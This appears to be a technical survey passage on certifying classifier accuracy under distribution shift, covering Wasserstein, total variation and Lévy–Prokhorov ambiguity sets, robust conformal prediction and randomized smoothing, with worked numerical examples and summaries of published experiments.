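Wasserstein distances of finite order are less sensitive to a few long moves, because they limit an average. In a ball of order p and radius ε, the adversary may choose any moves for which the mean of d(z, z′)^p is at most ε^p. An adversary who wants to cause as many mistakes as possible spends this budget on the inputs nearest the decision boundary, as follows:

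1. Find each input's distance to the nearest point where the classifier is wrong. Inputs it already gets wrong have distance 0 and cost nothing.
2. Sort the inputs by this distance.
3. Move inputs across the boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out. The last input may move only in part.

Le and colleagues credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright with this solution for an average budget. It has the form of a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods.

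In the running example, order 1 and radius 1 limit the total of probability times distance moved to 1. Moving the 0.2 at 4 across the boundary uses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of this, and moving the 0.3 at 2 uses 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The remaining 0.15 is enough to move 0.033 of the probability at 0, which is 4.5 from the boundary, so the highest error is 0.533. At order 2 the highest error is 0.352, because long moves count for more, and at order 10 it is about 0.2001, close to the W∞ value of 0.2.

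The table gives the highest error in each ball, with the shift's own distance from P as the radius.

| Shift | True error | TV bound | Order 1 | Order 2 | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1 |
| C | 0.22 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1 |

For shift B, the radii are 0.24 at order 1, 1.2 at order 2 and 8 for W∞. The finite orders avoid the useless bound of 1 for shifts B and C, but none of their bounds is close to the true error.

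A finite-order Wasserstein ball contains the W∞ ball of the same radius, since an average is never greater than the maximum. Khim and Loh, as well as Pydi and Jog, conclude that the worst-case loss over the finite-order ball is at least as high as over the W∞ ball. Certified accuracy at radius ε therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on distributions that are within ε of P only on average.

For linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(θ·x + b)), the usual bound for a Wasserstein ball adds ε‖θ‖_q to the mean loss. Khim and Loh's bound for an adversary with a hard limit multiplies this term by the share of inputs that have a positive loss after the attack. If ε‖θ‖_q is 0.25 and the share is 10%, their bound adds only 0.025.

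The worst distribution also takes a different form under W∞ than under a Wasserstein distance of finite order. For a sample of n inputs, the W∞ adversary moves each input to a single point. *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) proves that n + 1 points are enough at finite order, so the adversary has to split at most one input. At finite order, a worst distribution may not exist if the range of inputs is unbounded. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives an example at order 1 in which the adversary can keep increasing the loss by moving a smaller share of the probability farther away.

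### Putting a price on distance

A limit on the average links all the inputs, because budget spent on one is not available for another. Replacing the limit with a price separates them again:

highest mean loss = the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of λε^p + the mean over P of max over z′ of [loss(z′) − λ d(z, z′)^p]

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) proves this formula for order 1, and *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* proves it for general p if the loss doesn't grow too fast with distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) interprets the second term as an ordinary mean loss after each input moves to the point that is worst once the penalty is taken into account.

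For the running example at order 1 and radius 1, the best multiplier is 1/4.5. With it, the adversary gains from attacking the inputs at 4 and 2, and neither gains nor loses by attacking the input at 0. The formula gives 0.222 + 0.178 + 0.133 = 0.533, which agrees with the knapsack calculation.

Sinha and co-authors turned this formula into a training method in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017). The method fixes the weight on the distance penalty rather than the radius. Suppose p is 2 and the gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate. If the weight is high enough, the penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the penalized loss has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. Under a hard limit on distance, gradient ascent can stop at a local peak and miss the worst point. Any fixed weight also gives a valid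 bound at every radius, because the formula takes the minimum over weights.

The high penalty on moving inputs is also the method's main limitation, since it discourages all but small moves. Khim and Loh note that its statistical guarantees apply only to sufficiently small perturbations. The method also puts no limit on how far a single input can move, and it needs a smooth training loss instead of classification error. Le and colleagues describe a hard limit on how far each input can move, the W∞ case, as the standard way of evaluating robustness.

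### Experiments at orders 1, 2 and infinity

In a paper that first appeared in October 2025, Le and colleagues measured the accuracy of 18 image classifiers under attacks at all three orders. Ten of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and four on ImageNet. They measured distance as the largest change to any pixel. The radius was 8/255 (8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255) for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

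Their attack has two stages. In the first, it looks for the nearest mistake to each correctly classified image:

1. Choose the wrong labels with the highest scores, for example the top three on CIFAR-10.
2. For each of these labels, move the image in steps of ε/4 in the direction that raises that label's score fastest relative to the correct one. Stop after 16 steps, or as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.
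3. Bisect the last step eight times to locate the boundary more precisely, and keep the nearest mistake found.

The search extends to 4ε because an adversary whose budget limits the average distance can move some images farther than ε. In the second stage, a linear program computes how much probability to assign to each mistake.

The table shows the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks in the study reached on a ResNet-18 network for each data set.

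| Data set | Radius | Clean | W∞ | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

The first network classifies at most 55.5% of the images correctly if each may change by up to 8/255, and at most 12.9% if the changes only have to average 8/255. Larger networks show the same pattern. One network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 93.7% on clean images to 73.8% under W∞, 42.6% at order 2 and 28.5% at order 1. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that does best on clean images falls from 94.8% to 0% at all three orders.

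These figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and only the zeros are certain to be exact. On CIFAR-100 at order 1, for example, the bound from the new search is 2.0%, but an older attack lowers accuracy to 0.0%.

The second stage makes a difference only at finite orders. At order 2, it lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with moving each image entirely to the one point the older attack returned. At order infinity, the problem separates into one for each image, and the second stage changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The strongest attack at order infinity was AutoAttack, an established combination of several attacks. It took 104 minutes on the CIFAR-10 network, while the new search took 4 minutes.

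### When the training loss ranks classifiers wrongly

The identity holds for each loss separately, so a developer who trains against the worst cross-entropy in a W∞ ball may not get the classifier with the lowest adversarial error. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks classifiers the same way as worst-case error only if it is a positive multiple of classification error plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition at any order.

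Ranking classifiers by worst-case cross-entropy can give almost the opposite order to ranking them by adversarial error. Suppose there are two labels, and an adversary can push 90% of the inputs to a point where the first classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.499. Everywhere else, this classifier is right and almost certain. Its worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.63 and its adversarial error is 90%. A second classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 everywhere, so it is never wrong, but its cross-entropy is 0.67. Minimizing worst-case cross-entropy would therefore select the first. Le and colleagues also found a milder reversal between two existing CIFAR-10 networks. Under attack, one had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the other at all three orders.

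Dividing the worst-case cross-entropy by ln 2 (about 0.693) still gives a valid upper bound on adversarial error, because every mistake has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2. For the second classifier this bound is 97%, although its true adversarial error is 0.

### Whether the identity is only a new name

For one fixed classifier, the identity only renames the adversarial error, which developers try to reduce in adversarial training by training the classifier on perturbed inputs. The worst error in the W∞ ball is the same quantity and is just as hard to compute. The description in terms of distributions is more useful when a developer compares many classifiers or wants to generalize from a sample.

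The W∞ ball is convex, because mixing two distributions in the ball also mixes their couplings, and the mixed coupling moves no mass farther than the original couplings did. The mean loss is also linear in Q, so with finitely many points and candidate classifiers, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If the developer may choose among the candidates at random, the lowest worst-case error the developer can guarantee equals the highest error the adversary can force with a single Q.

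For example, suppose every clean input is at 0 and the radius is 1. One candidate errs only at −1 and the other only at 1. Each has an adversarial error of 1, but tossing a coin to choose between them after the adversary has moved gives an error of 0.5. No other way of choosing does better, because both candidates have an error of 0.5 under a Q with half its probability at −1 and half at 1.

The identity also turns statistical results about adversarial training into results about every distribution in the ball. For linear classifiers and a suitable loss between 0 and 1, such as the hinge loss capped at 1, Khim and Loh prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

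adversarial loss on P ≤ adversarial loss on the sample + 2M₂R/√n + εM_q/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

M₂ and M_q are upper limits on ‖θ‖₂ and ‖θ‖_q, and R is an upper limit on the Euclidean length of an input. The bound holds for all classifiers within these limits at once, so the developer may use the same sample to choose among them. The capped hinge loss is never below the classification error, so the right-hand side also bounds the error on every Q within W∞ distance ε of P.

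With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, brightness between 0 and 1, and limits that match the weights of ±0.01 used earlier, the three added terms total 8.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The term containing ε contributes only 0.1 points. For this class of classifiers, the adversary can greatly increase the loss on the sample but hardly affects how well that loss generalizes to P.

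## Shifts that combine many small moves with a few large ones

For shift C, the TV bound and the W∞ bound both allow an error of 1, although the true error is 0.22. The many short moves make TV large, and the few long ones make W∞ large. A bound that treats the short and long moves separately gives exactly 0.22.

### The displacement curve

For each length t, let D(t) be the smallest share of the probability that has to move farther than t to turn P into Q:

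D(t) = the minimum, over all couplings π, of the probability that d(z, z′) > t

This function is the displacement curve. At t = 0 every move counts, so D(0) is TV. The curve never rises as t grows, and the smallest t at which it reaches 0 is W∞. The flow algorithm for W∞ also computes the curve, because D(t) is the share of probability mass that the maximum flow at threshold t leaves unmatched.

In shift C, every clean input is at least 1 away from every shifted one, so D(t) is 1 for all t below 1. At t = 1, the flow carries 0.48 from 0 to 1, 0.3 from 2 to 3 and 0.2 from 4 to 5. The remaining 0.02 must move to 12, and the nearest clean input is at 4, so D(t) stays at 0.02 until t reaches 8.

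| Shift | D(t) for t below 1 | D(t) for t from 1 to just below 8 | D(t) for t of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

D(t) is also the largest value of P(B) − Q(B_t) over all events B, where B_t again contains every point within distance t of B. For shift C at t = 1, the event {0, 2, 4} has probability 1 under P, and its neighbourhood has probability 0.98 under Q.

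Different lengths may need different couplings, as they do in the four-input example, so the curve need not describe any single plan.

Dłotko and Hellmer (2022), in *Bottleneck Profiles and Discrete Prokhorov Metrics for Persistence Diagrams*, study a version that counts matched points instead of probability. They wanted more detail than W∞, which records only the single largest difference. If one diagram has four points and another has the same points shifted by 3, W∞ is 3 whether all four points moved or only two, while their curve starts at 4 in one case and 2 in the other. They also prove a kind of triangle inequality, which holds for probability distributions too:

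D(s + t) from P to R ≤ D(s) from P to Q + D(t) from Q to R

Anything that ends up more than s + t from where it started must have moved more than s on the way to Q or more than t from Q to R.

When the data have a gap, sampling error affects the curve less than it affects W∞. In the earlier example of 510 zeros and 490 tens drawn from an even split, W∞ is 10, but D(t) is 0.01 for every t below 10, and D(t) tends to 0 as the sample grows. The TV between two samples of continuous inputs is always 1, but the curve can still be informative because inputs within a positive distance t of each other count as matched. Photographs remain difficult because two samples contain few close neighbours, so D(t) stays near 1 until t is about as large as the distance between unrelated pictures.

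### Lévy–Prokhorov sets

A Lévy–Prokhorov (LP) ambiguity set contains every distribution Q for which D(ε) is at most ρ, so at most a share ρ of the probability may move farther than ε, and that share may go anywhere. Setting ε = 0 gives the TV ball of radius ρ, and setting ρ = 0 gives the W∞ ball of radius ε.

The original Prokhorov metric, from 1956, uses one number for both limits, the smallest r for which at most a share r of the probability has to move farther than r. Because this compares a share with a length, the distance can depend on the unit of length. Shifts A and C both have a Prokhorov distance of 1, which becomes 0.1 if the unit is ten times as long, while shift B has a distance of 0.02 in either case. Using separate values for ε and ρ avoids comparing a share with a length.

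*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) uses LP sets to deal with faulty training data, in which every measurement is slightly noisy and a small fraction is entirely wrong. The developer has data from the corrupted distribution and wants a guarantee on the clean one. D(t) stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, so the same set works. The paper combines this set with a second ambiguity set, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to cover sampling error.

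Aolaritei and colleagues prove that every distribution in an LP set arises in two steps. The first goes from P to an intermediate distribution P̃ within W∞ distance ε, and the second goes from P̃ to a distribution Q within TV distance ρ. For finitely many points, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take any Q in the set and a coupling that moves at most ρ of the probability farther than ε. Carry out only the moves of length ε or less, and leave everything else in place. This produces P̃, and nothing has moved farther than ε.
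2. Carry out the long moves. They involve at most ρ of the probability, so TV(P̃, Q) is at most ρ.
3. Conversely, suppose Q comes from a W∞ move of at most ε followed by a TV change of at most ρ. Some coupling for the TV change leaves all but ρ of the probability in place, and what it leaves in place has moved at most ε in total. Q is therefore in the set.

For shift C, P̃ has 0.02 on 0, 0.48 on 1, 0.3 on 3 and 0.2 on 5. Moving the 0.02 from 0 to 12 then gives Q. Making the long moves first also gives Q.

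The adversary may edit every input by at most ε and replace a share ρ of the inputs. Aolaritei and colleagues show that the adversary can choose which inputs to replace, and with what, based on the inputs themselves. It can therefore save the replacements for inputs that small edits can't cause the classifier to misclassify.

### The combined bound

The decomposition gives a bound on the error at once. The error on P̃ is at most the adversarial error at radius ε, and the TV step adds at most ρ:

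error under Q ≤ adversarial error at radius ε + ρ

For shift C with ε = 1 and ρ = 0.02, this is 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22, the true error.

If Q is known, the bound holds at every ε with ρ = D(ε), so one can choose the ε that gives the lowest bound. For shift C, any ε below 1 gives a bound of at least 1, and ε = 2.5 gives 0.52, because the input at 2 can then cross the threshold of 4.5. The lowest bounds for shifts A and B are 0.2 and 0.02, which equal the true errors. In general, the true error may be lower than the bound, since a shift may move inputs without causing mistakes.

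This bound, capped at 1, is the smallest that holds for the whole LP set. The adversary can move every input within ε of a mistake to that mistake, and replace a share ρ of inputs chosen from the rest. A replaced input may also have a new label, because changing a label is a move of infinite length and so counts towards ρ. The earlier rise in harmful files from 10% to 11% made W∞ infinite, but in an LP set it uses only 0.01 of ρ.

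For a loss between 0 and 1, the exact worst case combines the formulas for the two separate balls:

worst mean loss = ρ × (highest possible loss) + (1 − ρ) × (mean of loss_ε over the worst share 1 − ρ of P)

The adversary first moves each input to the point within ε where the loss is highest. It then takes the share ρ of inputs whose resulting loss is lowest and moves them to the point with the highest loss overall. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) finds that the worst case for training data is similar and consists of perturbed copies of the data points and one "poisoned" point with the highest loss.

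The bound also applies when certified accuracy is estimated from a sample. In the earlier example, where 620 of 1,000 test inputs were certified, the certified accuracy on P is at least 57.7% after allowing for sampling error. An adversary who can also replace 2% of the inputs cannot lower accuracy below 55.7%.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Some systems output a set of labels instead of a single one. Conformal prediction constructs these sets so that they contain the correct label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. A common version has four steps:

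1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the label.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of n labelled calibration examples.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, round (1 − α)(n + 1) up to a whole number k and use the kth smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most the threshold.

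With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

To allow for a shift, Aolaritei and colleagues work with the scores instead of the inputs. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, a move of at most ε changes it by at most Lε. An LP shift of the data with parameters ε and ρ therefore produces an LP shift of the scores with parameters Lε and ρ, and scores are single numbers. Let F(q) be the share of clean scores that are at most q, and F⁻¹(u) the clean quantile at level u. Over the LP set of scores,

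lowest coverage at threshold q = F(q − Lε) − ρ

highest quantile at level u = F⁻¹(u + ρ) + Lε

The coverage formula applies the combined bound to the event that the correct label's score exceeds q. Short moves can push a score past q only if it was already above q − Lε, and replacements add at most ρ to the event's probability. An adversary can come as close as desired to this limit by raising every score by Lε and then lifting a share ρ from just below the threshold to just above it. If ρ is greater than 1 − u, the adversary can make the quantile arbitrarily high, so no finite threshold is safe.

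A robust threshold therefore uses a quantile level that is higher by ρ and adds Lε to the resulting quantile. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two corrections to safe planning. With n calibration examples, Aolaritei and colleagues prove that coverage is at least ⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉/(n + 1) − ρ, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 examples, a target of 90% and ρ = 0.02, this bound is 89.9%. A slightly higher quantile level restores 90%, making the threshold the 922nd smallest score plus Lε. A larger ε makes the sets of labels larger but doesn't reduce the guaranteed coverage, because the threshold already allows for it.

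This coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give lower coverage. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive thresholds for LP shifts that reach the target with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. They also note that raising the quantile level hardly changes the threshold where calibration scores are dense, but can raise it far too much where they are sparse. The effect of a given ρ on the threshold therefore depends on the tail of the scores.

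### Tests on digits, photographs and camera traps

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method with a target coverage of 90%. On ImageNet and the handwritten digits of MNIST, they added random noise between −u and u to every channel of every pixel of the test images and replaced a fraction p of the test labels with a neighbouring label. The three settings of (p, u) were (0.01, 0.25), (0.025, 0.5) and (0.05, 1.0), with u on the scale of the normalized images. They repeated each test on 30 random splits into calibration and test data.

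Aolaritei and colleagues set ρ = p and ε = u, with L = 2. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell further below 90% as the shift grew. The LP method and an earlier robust method based on the chi-squared divergence both kept their coverage in every setting. These two methods produced prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the LP method's sets were much smaller on MNIST. The researchers had to tune the radius of the chi-squared method separately for each setting.

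These results support the method for random noise, but the choice of L = 2 leaves them without a proof. Aolaritei and colleagues chose this small value because it worked in the tests, after estimates of the true Lipschitz constant gave very loose bounds. An adversary who could choose the noise within the same limits might raise the scores by much more than 2u.

The third test used iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras. Calibration images came from the cameras used in training, and test images from cameras in other places, with different light, backgrounds and mixes of species. The local and global parts of this shift were unknown, so Aolaritei and colleagues tried score shifts from 0 to 2 and values of ρ from 0 to 0.02. Many combinations reached 90% coverage, and those that only just reached it gave sets of about 7 labels out of 182. Finding those combinations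 required the correct labels of the shifted images, which a developer usually doesn't have in advance. They leave automatic estimation of ε and ρ to future work.

### From an average distance to an exceptional share

Sometimes a developer has a limit μ on the average distance that probability moves, but no limit on the longest move. Markov's inequality turns this into an LP set. At most a share μ/R can move farther than R, since otherwise those moves alone would bring the average above μ. D(R) is therefore at most μ/R, and the combined bound becomes

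error under Q ≤ adversarial error at radius R + μ/R, for every R > 0

Campi, Carè and colleagues prove this inequality in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025). In the running example with μ = 1, the best R is just below 2.5, where the adversarial error is still 0.2 and μ/R is about 0.4. The bound is therefore 0.6, and the exact worst case is 0.533. Computing the exact value requires every input's distance to its nearest mistake, but the bound needs the adversarial error at only one radius.

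The same argument works for a Wasserstein distance of any finite order p. Dłotko and Hellmer prove the version for matched points. For probability distributions, the bound is D(t) ≤ (W_p/t)^p. As p grows, the right-hand side tends to 0 for every t above W∞.

A small R keeps the adversarial error low but makes μ/R large. Suppose a classifier's clean error is 3% and its adversarial error rises by 1 percentage point for each brightness step by which the adversary may change an image. If images change by μ = 0.04 steps on average, the bound is lowest at R = 2 steps, where it is 3% + 2% + 2% = 7%. Halving μ lowers the bound only to 5.8%, because the part above the clean error is proportional to the square root of μ.

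Campi and colleagues tested the method on a simple problem. They drew 500 points uniformly from a disc of radius 1 and took the smallest convex region containing them all. A new point that falls outside this region counts as an error. For shifts with an average displacement of at most 0.001, they tried 30 values of R, and the best gave an error bound of 20.9% at 99.9% confidence. They then built two shifts within this displacement limit. Moving the outermost part of the distribution to the edge of the disc gave an error of 7.2%, and moving probability from just inside the learned region to just outside it gave 11.8%. With 2,000 points and an average displacement of 0.0001, the bound was 6.6% and the two errors were 2.6% and 3.7%.

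Those bounds are within a factor of two of the more damaging shift, even though they hold for any distribution of points. Campi and colleagues estimate the adversarial error from the training data alone by counting the points whose surroundings cross or touch the boundary of the learned region. This estimate requires a convex training problem, which rules out most neural networks, but the Markov step applies to any classifier. Testing 30 radii multiplies the probability of a false bound by up to 30, so each test needs a stricter confidence level. A developer with separate test data can avoid the stricter level by using the band around the whole curve of certified accuracy.

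Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the inequality to regions meant to contain a moving system's future path. In simulations, the share of paths that left the regions stayed below the bound. They warn that μ/R can become large for a big shift unless the user adjusts R. At a fixed R, the bound is useless once μ reaches R.

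### Choosing ε and ρ

When an adversary can make small edits to every input, TV is close to 1 and W∞ is the informative measure. The threat model sets ε, and ρ is 0. If some labels are also wrong or some files are damaged, ρ should be at least the fraction of examples affected. Raising ε to cover those examples instead would let the adversary make equally large changes to every input.

TV is the right measure when an adversary replaces a few inputs, with ε = 0 and ρ equal to the share of inputs the adversary controls. Estimating ρ from past data can be misleading. If 20 of 1,000 messages came from outside a company, the true share is at most about 2.9% with 95% confidence, but an attacker can raise that share by sending more messages. Limiting how many messages the filter accepts from outsiders gives a value of ρ that the attacker can't exceed.

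Edits to a few features, such as three words in a message or a sticker on a road sign, need a different metric. TV is 1 if the adversary edits every input, and the usual distances between images treat a large local change as a long move. In a 784-pixel image, changing one pixel from black to white has a Euclidean length of 1, but a radius of 1 also allows every pixel to change by 9 brightness steps. If distance is instead the number of features that differ, W∞ is informative again, and ε is the number of features the adversary may change. For inputs with 100 yes-or-no features and ε = 3, a program can certify an input by checking all 166,751 versions within that distance. Pixels have too many possible values for this, so they need other certificates.

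Natural drift usually combines both kinds of movement. A new camera changes every picture slightly, while a new location brings in subjects absent from the old pictures. An LP set with positive ε and ρ suits this case. To set the two values, a developer can photograph the same scenes with the old and new cameras. The pairs form a sample from a coupling, so the share of pairs farther apart than ε estimates an upper bound on D(ε). If 15 of 1,000 pairs are farther apart, the true share is at most about 2.3% with 95% confidence. The paired photographs don't measure changes in the mix of subjects, which add to ρ. The guarantee lasts only while both limits hold, and later drift can be larger than the drift between the two cameras.

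## Certificates from random noise

Certifying an input from its margin requires a Lipschitz constant, and the constants available for deep networks are usually far too large. A smoothed classifier avoids this problem by adding random noise to many copies of the input, running an ordinary base classifier on each, and returning the most common label. The vote for a label is the probability that the base classifier assigns it to a noisy copy. The base classifier's answers may change abruptly as the input moves, but the vote changes slowly, and TV limits how fast.

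### How noise makes nearby inputs overlap

Two different inputs have a TV of 1 if each is treated as a distribution on a single point. If the developer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, each input x becomes a Gaussian distribution centred on x, and the distributions of nearby inputs overlap.

Each vote is the probability of an event, so the votes at x and x′ differ by at most the TV between their clouds. If x and x′ are δ apart in Euclidean distance, this TV has a simple formula:

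1. The clouds have the same spread in every direction, so they differ only along the line through x and x′. Along that line they are two normal distributions whose centres are δ apart.
2. Each density is higher on its own side of the midpoint, so the event with the largest gap is the half-space of points nearer to x than to x′.
3. A noisy copy of x lands in this half-space with probability Φ(δ/2σ), and a noisy copy of x′ with probability Φ(−δ/2σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

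The difference is

TV = 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gives this derivation. The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula. In the earlier example, brightening 784 independent pixels by 0.01 each produced a TV of about 0.9996. This change has a Euclidean length of 0.28, so after adding noise with σ = 0.5, the TV is at most 0.22.

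A label with a vote above ½ always wins. If the winning label at x has a vote of p, it also wins at every point within distance δ as long as p − TV is above ½, which means

δ < 2σΦ⁻¹(p/2 + ¼)

For example, let σ = 0.5, δ = 0.25 and p = 0.8. TV is 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 0.197, so the vote stays above about 0.603. The certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.65), or about 0.385.

### A larger radius from the same vote

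We can derive a tighter bound than the TV bound from p, σ and δ. Let A be the set of noisy copies that receive the winning label. A has probability p under the cloud around x, and the worst possible vote is the lowest probability A can have under the cloud around x′.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst A contains the points where the density around x′ is lowest relative to the density around x, up to a total probability of p. For Gaussian noise this ratio rises steadily in the direction from x to x′, so the worst A is a half-space. Its boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in that direction, but only σΦ⁻¹(p) − δ from x′. The vote at x′ is therefore at least

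Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

which is above ½ when δ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, present the argument in this form. In the example, the vote at x′ is at least 0.634 and the certified radius is 0.421. A linear base classifier whose boundary is the edge of the half-space attains the bound, so a developer who knows only p and σ can't improve on it.

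The TV bound is lower because the vote can fall by the full TV only if A is exactly the half-space nearer to x than to x′. That half-space has probability 0.599 around x, but the vote is 0.8, so A must also contain points beyond the midpoint with a total probability of 0.201 around x. The noise around x′ is denser there, so these points have a probability of at least 0.232 around x′. The half-space adds 0.401, for a total of 0.634. The TV bound includes only 0.201 for the extra points, which gives 0.603.

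The loss grows with the vote. The table shows both radii for σ = 0.5.

| Vote p | Radius from TV | Neyman–Pearson radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.421 |
| 0.9 | 0.524 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.659 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.673 | 1.545 |

As the vote approaches 1, the radius from TV approaches 1.35σ, while the Neyman–Pearson radius grows without limit.

Comparing the two clouds with unequal weights closes the gap. For each c > 0, let H_c be the largest value, over all events B, of the probability of B around x minus c times its probability around x′. The vote at x′ is then at least (p − H_c)/c. TV is the case c = 1. In the example, c = 0.744 gives H_c = 0.3286 and a vote of at least 0.634. The H_c are called hockey-stick divergences, and Rose and Oprea (2026) point out in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that they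 characterize the tightest certificates.

With more than two labels, a label can win with less than half of the vote. Cohen and co-authors proved in 2019 that if the two highest vote shares are p_a and p_b, the winner stays the same within a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)). *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) restates this theorem. At σ = 0.5, vote shares of 0.45 and 0.2 give a radius of 0.18.

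### From one input to a whole distribution

Kumar and colleagues use the total variation between the distributions of noisy copies of two inputs to bound average accuracy over a Wasserstein ball. Their classifier returns the base classifier's label for a single noisy copy instead of taking a vote, so its accuracy at an input is the probability that this label is correct.

Suppose a function ψ is concave and never decreases, and the noise clouds of any two inputs at distance t have a TV of at most ψ(t). The theorem states that for every Q whose order-1 Wasserstein distance from P is at most ε,

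|average accuracy on P − average accuracy on Q| ≤ ψ(ε)

The proof has four steps:

1. Take a coupling of P and Q that moves probability by at most ε on average. Changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so the coupling changes no labels.
2. Consider one move in the coupling, of length t. The accuracies at its two ends are the probabilities that the two noise clouds give to the same event, so they differ by at most ψ(t).
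3. Average over all the moves. The two average accuracies differ by at most the mean of ψ(t).
4. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a concave function is at most the function of the mean. The mean of ψ(t) is therefore at most ψ(mean of t), which is at most ψ(ε) because ψ never decreases.

Only the last step uses concavity, and the theorem fails without it. Suppose ψ(t) were 0 for moves shorter than 1 and 1 for all others. An adversary could move half of the inputs by 1 and leave the rest alone. The average move would be 0.5 and ψ(0.5) is 0, but accuracy could fall by 50 percentage points. For Gaussian noise, 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1 is concave for t ≥ 0, because its slope is proportional to the normal density, which falls as t grows. (In one sentence of Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, the published version of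 the paper, the word is "convex", but the theorem needs a concave function.)

If W∞(P, Q) is at most ε, there is a coupling in which every move is at most ε, so ψ(t) is at most ψ(ε) for each move. Step 4 then doesn't need Jensen's inequality, so ψ need not be concave.

A W∞ limit also allows the better Neyman–Pearson bound. An input with accuracy p keeps an accuracy of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) after any move of at most ε. This expression is a convex function of p, so Jensen's inequality now works in the developer's favour, and an average accuracy of a on P guarantees

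average accuracy on Q ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − ε/σ)

With σ = 0.5, ε = 0.25 and an average accuracy of 80%, the guarantee is 63.4%, compared with 60.3% from TV. The 63.4% doesn't hold if the limit of 0.25 applies only to the average move. Suppose every input has an accuracy of 80%, and the base classifier is as vulnerable as the Neyman–Pearson bound allows. An adversary who moves 40% of the inputs by 0.625 and leaves the rest unchanged lowers the accuracy on the moved inputs to 34% and the overall average to 61.7%.

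Voting does much better in this example. If each input has an accuracy of 0.8 on single noisy copies, the vote is right on every input, with a certified radius of 0.42. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is therefore 100%, and this guarantee also holds for every Q in the W∞ ball. Voting can also do worse. With only two labels, the vote is wrong on every input whose accuracy on single noisy copies is below ½. If half of the inputs have an accuracy of 1 and half have 0.4, single answers are right 70% of the time and the vote only 50%.

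### Experiments with colours, pixels and poisoned data

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues applied the theorem to ResNet-110 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first studied colour shifts, which are large when measured pixel by pixel but take only a few numbers to describe. A colour shift multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by its own power of 2 and rescales the image. Its length is the Euclidean norm of the three exponents, so doubling the red channel alone is a shift of length 1.

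The developer adds Gaussian noise to the exponents instead of the pixels. Applying two colour shifts in a row adds their exponents, so the noisy versions of an image and of its shifted copy come from two Gaussians over three exponents. By the data processing inequality, the TV between the two distributions of noisy images is no larger than the TV between those Gaussians. In one comparison with σ = 10, a shift of length 1 reduces the guaranteed accuracy by 4 percentage points.

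For shifts in hue, the noise rotates all of an image's hues by a random angle, uniform around the colour circle. After this noise is applied, an image and any hue-rotated version of it have the same distribution, so the TV between them is 0 and the certified accuracy is the same however far the hues rotate. The best network reached 87.9%. Computing a certificate for a whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, at 99.9% confidence.

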